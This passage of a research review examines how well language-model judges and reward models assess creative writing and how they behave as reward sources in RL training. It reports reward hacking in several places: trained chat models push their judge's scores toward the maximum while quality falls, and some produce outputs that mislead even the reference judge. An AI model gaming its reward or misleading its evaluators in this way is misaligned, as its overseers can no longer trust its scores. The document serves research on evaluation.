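Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where the published percentages imply only 11 pairs. One model got two of them right and another got nine. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 15 points. In English, the percentages imply 23 pairs for scripts and 25 for poetry, but 321 for fiction. A judge equally good at every English genre would still show a standard deviation of between 6 and 7 points across them by chance. The reward models' actual standard deviation averages about 9 points, so the real variation is much smaller than the extremes suggest.

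A few differences in the larger genres do seem real. DeepSeek-R1, which Ying and colleagues tested without further training, agreed with the annotators on 57.4% of the functional documents but only 40.8% of the English fiction. Guessing would rarely score that low on 321 pairs, so R1 probably prefers qualities in fiction that these annotators disliked. On Chinese fiction it scored 61.6%. The difference may come from who did the scoring, or from the more obvious faults in many of the rejected Chinese texts.

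### Do reasoning models judge writing better?

Ying and colleagues tested 14 general models as judges, asking each to pick the better text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The four they class as reasoning-enhanced averaged 55.9% in English, and the other ten averaged 55.3%. The classification is odd because the second group includes R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a "thinking" agent from ByteDance. Moving these four to the reasoning group changes the averages to 56.6% and 54.0%. Either way, the difference between the groups is much smaller than the spread within each. The best judge was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, at 68.7%, and one of the worst was OpenAI's o3 with high reasoning effort, at 48.1%.

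A fairer test changes only whether the model thinks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, as part of LongJudgeBench, which covers research reports, surveys and other long texts. The creative-writing part tests new judges on 263 pairs sampled from WritingPreferenceBench, with their existing labels. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% with thinking off and 63.9% with it on. That 2.3-point difference is smaller than the roughly 8 points needed for significance if the two scores were independent. Giving the judge a written rubric didn't help in either mode.

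The other judges in LongJudgeBench include much newer models, and none did better than Qwen3-32B on the writing pairs.

| Judge, without a rubric or reference | Creative writing | Checking final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 59.8 |
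| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 57.9 |

The last column comes from a part of the benchmark in which the judge reads a long solution and decides whether its final answer is correct. GPT-5.2 beats the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini by 31 points there, but by only 1.6 points on creative writing. The two models differ in far more than reasoning training, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. It does show that one judge can be much better than another at checking answers but only slightly better at judging prose. Qwen3-32B scored 3.8 points lower at checking answers with thinking than without, although this drop could be chance.

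A third comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. On LitBench, a larger benchmark of short stories, R1 agrees with readers on 71.0% of the pairs and V3 on 70.0%. With 2,480 pairs, the gap would need to be about 2.5 points to be statistically significant, so even R1's full training brought no clear gain in judging stories.

### LitBench: explaining the verdict made it worse

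*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its stories from a Reddit forum where users post writing prompts, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In each pair of stories, it labels the one with more upvotes as better.

Raw vote counts would be a poor label, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. An early story has more time to collect votes, so they used only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer helped to predict the winner. The test set contains stories posted since January 2023, and the 43,827 training pairs come from earlier years.

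Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small scalar model levelled off at about 65% when trained on pairs not filtered for posting time, and at about 70% when trained on pairs not filtered for length, although both training sets were far larger than the final one.

Fein and colleagues then trained three kinds of judge on the filtered pairs: a scalar reward model, a generative model that answers only "A" or "B", and a generative model that explains its choice before giving it.

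| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 78% |
| Generative model, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative model, reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no further training | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no further training | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, no further training | 70% |

This compares scalar and generative judges better than WritingPreferenceBench does, because all three kinds of judge learned from the same pairs. The generative design brought no advantage, and writing out reasons lowered the score by about 6 points, well beyond the margin of error.

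That loss doesn't show that reasoning is always bad for judging fiction. The model learned its reasoning by copying explanations from GPT-4.1, which agrees with the votes only 70% of the time. It may have picked up GPT-4.1's taste too, which would have overridden some of what it could have learned from the votes. The reasoning models also improved with size, reaching about 74%, while the verdict-only models hardly changed. None of these judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about that method.

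The explanations of the untrained judges weren't very informative either. Fein and colleagues found that judges that discussed the plot were right 14.8% more often, but most other features of the text made little difference. Another benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), offers some support. A leading scalar model scored higher on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning (65.9%), while a generative judge scored lower on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning (65.7%). The paper suggests that variations in wording and format across long texts may distract generative judges.

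### Training judges on writing itself

The judge with the highest score on LitBench was trained mostly on LitBench's own training pairs. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small Qwen3 models on the 43,000 LitBench training pairs and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. The 8B version, which writes criteria suited to the prompt and then picks a winner, scored 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training.

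A table in the paper describes the 80.7% as agreement with proprietary AI judges, but it is almost certainly agreement with Reddit votes, because the comparison scores for Claude, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's models are identical to those Fein and colleagues measured against the votes. The paper doesn't test the judge without its criteria. Supervised fine-tuning produced the whole gain, without reinforcement learning. Even the 0.6B version rose from 47.7% to 72.8%, about the same score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so examples of what these readers like evidently matter far more than general ability.

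Reinforcement learning did seem to help in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only where both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. Only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed, so Gemini often disagreed with the screenwriters or changed its verdict with the order. The judge models first learned to copy this reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs labelled by agreement among several leading models.

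On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, reinforcement learning raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 58.2% to 64.5%, the 14B judge's from 61.8% to 66.7% and the 32B judge's from 63.1% to 68.3%. All three judges improved, each by close to the 6 points needed for statistical significance. The trained 32B judge also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (62.0%).

Li, Lei and colleagues credit explicit reasoning, because a scalar model built on the same 32B base reached only 54.1%. But they didn't train a generative model to give a verdict without reasons, which was the best type of generative judge in LitBench. The scalar model may also have done poorly because it had too little data. It has to learn how to score stories from the training pairs, and there were about a tenth as many human labels here as in LitBench. A generative model can already compare two stories before this training.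 The experiment shows that training on story preferences improves a reasoning judge, but it doesn't show that the reasoning makes the judge good.

General preference training seems to do much less for writing. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two judges with GRPO on 60,000 pairs covering general help, math, code, safety and writing, including some from LitBench's training set. The judges wrote a critique before each verdict, but the standard reward depended only on the verdict and its format. The researchers also tried a richer reward, described below.

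| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 52.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard reward | 62.3 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, richer reward | 65.4 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, untrained | 44.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, standard reward | 55.6 | 72.6 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, richer reward | 59.9 | 74.7 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

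The standard reward raised the two judges' scores by 10 to 11 points on RewardBench 2 and 4 to 7 on RM-Bench, where many of the pairs have checkable answers. On LitBench, one judge gained half a point and the other lost a little. On WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality, they gained 0.6 and 2.3 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that the same preference training can improve checkable judgments while barely changing literary ones.

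The richer reward takes the judge's reasons into account. For 12,000 of the pairs, people had written critiques explaining their preference. The researchers used these to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique should cover and checks the judge's critique against them. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique scores

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

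A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The judge gets this credit only when its verdict is also correct, so a lucky guess with poor reasons scores lower than a correct, well-argued verdict.

Both judges improved on both writing tests with this reward and a further step that helps the judge revise its critique when all its attempts fail. Removing the credit for critiques lowered the Gemma judge's score by 2.4 points on LitBench and 3.2 on WQ-Arena. The judges probably improved because they had learned more about the reasons people give. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since the critiques didn't get longer.

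In the same paper, a 14B RM-R1 judge scored 65.1% and 58.9% on the two writing benchmarks. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, scored 69.8% and 59.1%. RM-R1 did much better on RM-Bench, scoring 81.1% to UltraRM's 57.2%. Its large advantage in judging math and code therefore doesn't carry over to stories.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Training data explains part of the difference between LitBench's 78% and the much lower scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The LitBench judges were trained on tens of thousands of pairs with the same kind of label as the test, whereas the judges on WritingPreferenceBench had no such training. But untrained judges also score higher on LitBench. R1 scores 71.0% there and 49.3% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, so the tests must differ too.

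One difference between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench is who judges the writing. A LitBench label combines the votes of many Reddit users reading for entertainment, and Fein and colleagues noticed that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. A language model may have learned quite well what is popular on Reddit, and some newer models may have seen these same stories in training. WritingPreferenceBench uses a few trained annotators who follow a detailed guide, and a model has had less chance to learn their preferences.

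The benchmarks also control for different things. LitBench balances length carefully but doesn't screen out weak writing, so some losing stories are confusing or clumsy. WritingPreferenceBench removes the worst texts, but its preferred texts are longer on average.

Whether people or language models wrote the texts may matter even more. People wrote the LitBench stories, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench, and two polished machine-written texts may be harder to tell apart. An experiment by Fein and colleagues supports this. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their scalar model picked the best and the worst. When 46 people compared the two, they chose the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on LitBench, did no better than chance.

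The model's taste extends to new stories to some degree, and the researchers present its 57% agreement with readers as confirmation. But that is far below its 78% on Reddit, even though the model was choosing between the top and bottom of 64 stories, which should be easier than comparing two at random. Some of the drop reflects disagreement among the readers. The rest suggests that much of what the model learned from the 43,827 pairs was the taste of one forum's users.

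## Reasoning judges used to train other models on open-ended tasks

The LitBench judges chose between existing stories. A judge that supplies rewards during training has a harder task, because the model it grades keeps changing in response to its scores. If the judge overrates some feature of a response, the model will produce more and more of it. Even if this flaw lowers the judge's benchmark score by only a point or two, the overrated feature can come to dominate what the model writes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the judge's scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

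Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore tested judges by the models they train.

### A language model as the reference

Such an experiment needs some independent way to tell whether the trained models have improved. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge, and it both labelled the training data and graded the results:

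1. gpt-oss-120b scored responses to a broad mix of prompts, taken from the Tulu 3 project, from 0 to 9. This gave about 164,000 labelled examples.
2. Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned through fine-tuning to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8B, first learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO.
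3. Each judge rewarded three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) on about 117,000 other prompts, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. gpt-oss-120b scored the chat models' responses to 1,000 new prompts at different points in the training.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge that gave the score ŝ when the reference score was s received

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

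or −1 if its score was unusable. A judge that gave a 5 where the reference judge gave an 8 would get 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. For the distilled judges, this stage mostly fixed their formatting. Before it, 5–10% of their judgments were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and afterwards fewer than 1% were. So most of what these judges knew about quality came from copying.

### Agreement with another model

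Liu and colleagues also trained judges to compare two responses. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B picked the same response as gpt-oss-120b.

| Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Reasoning adds about 5 points in each row, and training on the verdicts of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, adds about 10 in each column. A judge trained on those verdicts that answers without reasoning therefore beats one that reasons but wasn't trained on them.

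None of these figures measures agreement with people. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b against human labels. The model picked the preferred response in 76.5% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with expert annotators, and in 64.5% of pairs from PPE Preference. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, did slightly better on PPE Preference. A judge could agree with gpt-oss-120b every time and still match fewer than two-thirds of users' votes on PPE Preference.

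Lai and colleagues also tested four pairs of thinking and non-thinking models on PPE Preference:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 64.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 60.4 | 61.5 |

Two scores rise and two fall, all by less than 2 points. Reasoning adds 5 points to Qwen3-8B's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and some of that gain may therefore come from making one reasoning model judge more like another.

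Agreement between a model judge and people can also drop sharply when the responses change. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. A language-model judge that had agreed well with people in earlier work preferred the reasoning models' stories 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2%.

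### Similar agreement, opposite results

Every chat model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Its training judge usually came to give it the top score of 9, while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

For models trained with the 4B and 8B distilled reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. However, the high-scoring models had learned to produce outputs that misled the judges, including gpt-oss-120b. High scores from gpt-oss-120b therefore show that the training judges had learned to score as it does, mistakes included, but not that the responses were good.

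The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the copying stage, provide the most relevant evidence on transfer. The table compares them with the other judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
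| 4B, reinforcement learning alone | 85.10 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written rubrics | 89.72 | Eventually fell |

The two 4B judges scored less than a point apart on a test of only 738 examples, but the models they trained turned out very differently. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4B distilled judge did, yet the models it trained still deteriorated. Giving the 14B judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt made it the most accurate in the table, but not a safer source of reward. Agreement on a fixed set of responses therefore did not predict which judges would be good for training other models, even though gpt-oss-120b supplied both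 the labels and the final grades.

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone started as reasoning models, reasoned before each score, and received a reward for scoring correctly. If general reasoning skill were enough to judge open-ended responses well, these judges should have been able to use it. But they didn't have gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to copy. RM-R1's developers likewise found that their 32B judge did better on chat after copying stronger models' judgments. Both results fit the claim that a judge learns the particular standards its developers train it on.

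But the distilled judges may have succeeded partly because they copied gpt-oss-120b's mistakes along with its reasoning. A model trained by any judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b will then fall if gpt-oss-120b doesn't make the same mistakes, but keep rising if it does. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential. It does seem to be essential for training models that score well with the reference judge, but their experiment can't show whether it also makes a judge better by human standards.

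The pattern was the same with pairwise judges, where only the model trained by the reasoning judge kept scoring high. That test covered only one chat model because comparing every response with the others in its group made training take about six times as long.

### Untrained judges and longer reasoning

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without any further training. Its scores for the chat models soon rose, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for them rose only a little. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned 4B judge's results came from what it learned from gpt-oss-120b, not from abilities Qwen3-4B already had.

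Lai and colleagues got better results with untrained judges, but those judges were larger. They trained a Qwen3-8B model on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using untrained Qwen3 models as judges. Its score on WildBench, the benchmark of real users' requests, rose from 72.8 to 79.4 with an 8B judge and to 83.7 with a 14B judge. Its Arena-Hard-V2 score rose from 26.5 to 46.6 with the 8B judge and to 51.0 with the 14B judge. However, language models grade both benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model trained with the 4B distilled judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, with outputs that had misled the judge. A higher Arena-Hard score is therefore only weak evidence of better writing.

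Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by having gpt-oss-120b make judgments with low, medium and high reasoning effort, then training an 8B judge on each set.

| Effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

The first 157 extra tokens add 6.1 points, and the next 781 add only 3.4. Models trained with the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, especially with Qwen2.5-7B, but on average they didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge.

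This favours long reasoning, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The target scores always came from gpt-oss-120b reasoning at high effort. For the low- and medium-effort judges, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples that gpt-oss-120b scored the same at that lower effort. That left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and roughly 165,000 for each of the others, and the low-effort judge probably lost the harder examples.

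Copying long reasoning also didn't work for judges of every size. Models trained by a 1.7B reasoning judge still deteriorated, although they reached a higher peak and deteriorated less than models trained by a 1.7B judge without reasoning.

### A later test on stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on creative writing, with what looks like the opposite result. Its reference judge is more closely tied to human taste because it learned from Reddit votes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench story pairs to name the better story without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

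The reference judge then labelled more pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on those labels. Some were fine-tuned to give only a verdict, while others were trained with GRPO to reason before giving one. Finally, the judges' verdicts were used to train Qwen3 models to write stories. Each model wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the training made the model more likely to write stories like the one picked.

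The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. Even so, the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the reference judge. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so the reference judge would prefer the better writer's story about 67% of the time. Only five of the eight gaps were clearly larger than the margin of error, which doesn't cover differences from one training run to another.

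Accuracy was also a poor guide among the reasoning judges themselves. One 4B judge reached 79.2% agreement after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better writer. In another run, the judge's own rating of its writer rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales aren't comparable, but their directions are.)

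The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no reference reasoning to copy because the reference judge gave only verdicts. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Copying the reasoning of an untrained Qwen3-32B raised a 4B judge's agreement only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. It seems to matter whose reasoning a judge copies, which would make sense if the judge is mainly learning someone's taste.

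A less flattering possibility is that the most successful judges shared the reference judge's quirks. In both studies they worked the same way it did, by reasoning in one study and by giving only a verdict in the other. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results but didn't test it.

They also didn't have people read the stories. A different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated stories from verdict-only training had the same opening line. Someone reading several of the stories would notice this repetition, but a judge can't when it sees only one pair at a time.

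### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues propose a reason why accurate judges can give bad rewards. In their example, a judge compares two replies to a user who froze during a presentation. One is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the bullets make the reply easier to scan. This choice would get full credit on a benchmark, but a judge that used the same reasoning in training would reward bullets whether or not the reply was kind.

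To measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for reasons that don't match the human ones, the researchers compared each judge's reasons with a reference set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced this set by combining the annotators' own reasons where these existed and writing reasons for the other human labels. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%) and on PPE Preference (65.2% and 65.1%). But on HelpSteer3, the reasons failed to match in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. When each judge was used to train a copy of the same model, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

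Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. After this kind of training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. A judge trained with a reward that also required matching reasons reached 76.3% accuracy and cut that share to 29.2%.

The same test included two 32B RM-R1 judges. The one that started from a distilled reasoning model scored 64.9% on the human votes in PPE Preference, and its reasons failed to match in 46.5% of its correct verdicts. The one that started from a chat model scored 65.6%, and its reasons failed to match in 30.0%. So starting from a reasoning model did not improve vote prediction, and the reasons looked worse. But the chat-based judge had been trained to imitate judgments from Claude and o3, which probably made its reasons more like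 Gemini's.

Mismatched reasons behind a judge's verdicts are a warning sign, but they don't always ruin the rewards it gives in training. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlates only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.38, with the average benchmark score of the models that the judges trained. The correlation rises to 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counts only if its reasons match too. This contrast seems to depend heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six other judges, whose results the paper lists in full, ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and at about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. Judges trained only on verdicts also produced better conversational models than untrained judges did, with WildBench scores of 84.3 against 79.4 at 8B and 88.1 against 83.7 at 14B.

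*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using reasons written by people, so it didn't rely on Gemini to determine what counts as a good reason. The researchers broke annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many each judge found. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's overlap with the human reasons was almost 50% lower. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will find the same points as people.

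One of their examples is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both judges picked the response that the annotators preferred. o3 checked the lengths and noticed that the rejected response never named the product. o3-mini gave credit for the emoji and for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. Even in this example, most of what people noticed and o3-mini missed could be checked.

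Wang and colleagues then rewarded a judge's correct verdicts in proportion to how well its reasons matched the human ones. The overlap between the judge's reasons and the human ones rose from 25% to 37%, and using the judge to train another model improved creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 by 7%. As in *EnGRICH*, the judges gained from learning people's reasons as well as their choices. However, a language model judged the creative writing, so that result needs the same caution as other Arena-Hard scores.

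### When accuracy does predict usefulness

The best evidence that a judge's accuracy matters comes from Frick and colleagues, who had people compare models trained with different judges. They used each of nine scalar reward models to pick preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices with DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted how the model trained on its choices would rank, with a correlation of about 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

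Accuracy on pairs with checkable answers also predicted the votes, though less well, and math was the most predictive of the five subjects. This mildly supports the broad view, since reward models that judged math better tended to produce chat models that people liked. But these were scalar models that differed in many other ways, so the ones that judged math better may simply have been better reward models overall.

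The training method probably explains much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues' results. Frick and colleagues' reward models ranked responses that Llama had written before training began, so Llama couldn't keep searching for responses that they scored too highly. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. Benchmark scores thus seem more informative about a judge that selects among ordinary responses than about one that a model can optimise against for hundreds of steps.

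Some mistakes also do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some are harmless in training and a few even help. Measures that weigh mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it poorly. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7B reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while training with a 72B one kept their length much more stable. Its developers concluded that such weaknesses matter more than a reward model's RewardBench score.

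High benchmark scores are therefore good evidence that judges such as J1 and RM-R1 can choose between existing responses of the kinds tested, but weaker evidence that these judges would train a good conversational model. A direct test would repeat Frick and colleagues' vote with models trained by reasoning judges. Liu, Lai, Raychev and their colleagues all relied on language models or automatic benchmarks to grade the models they trained.
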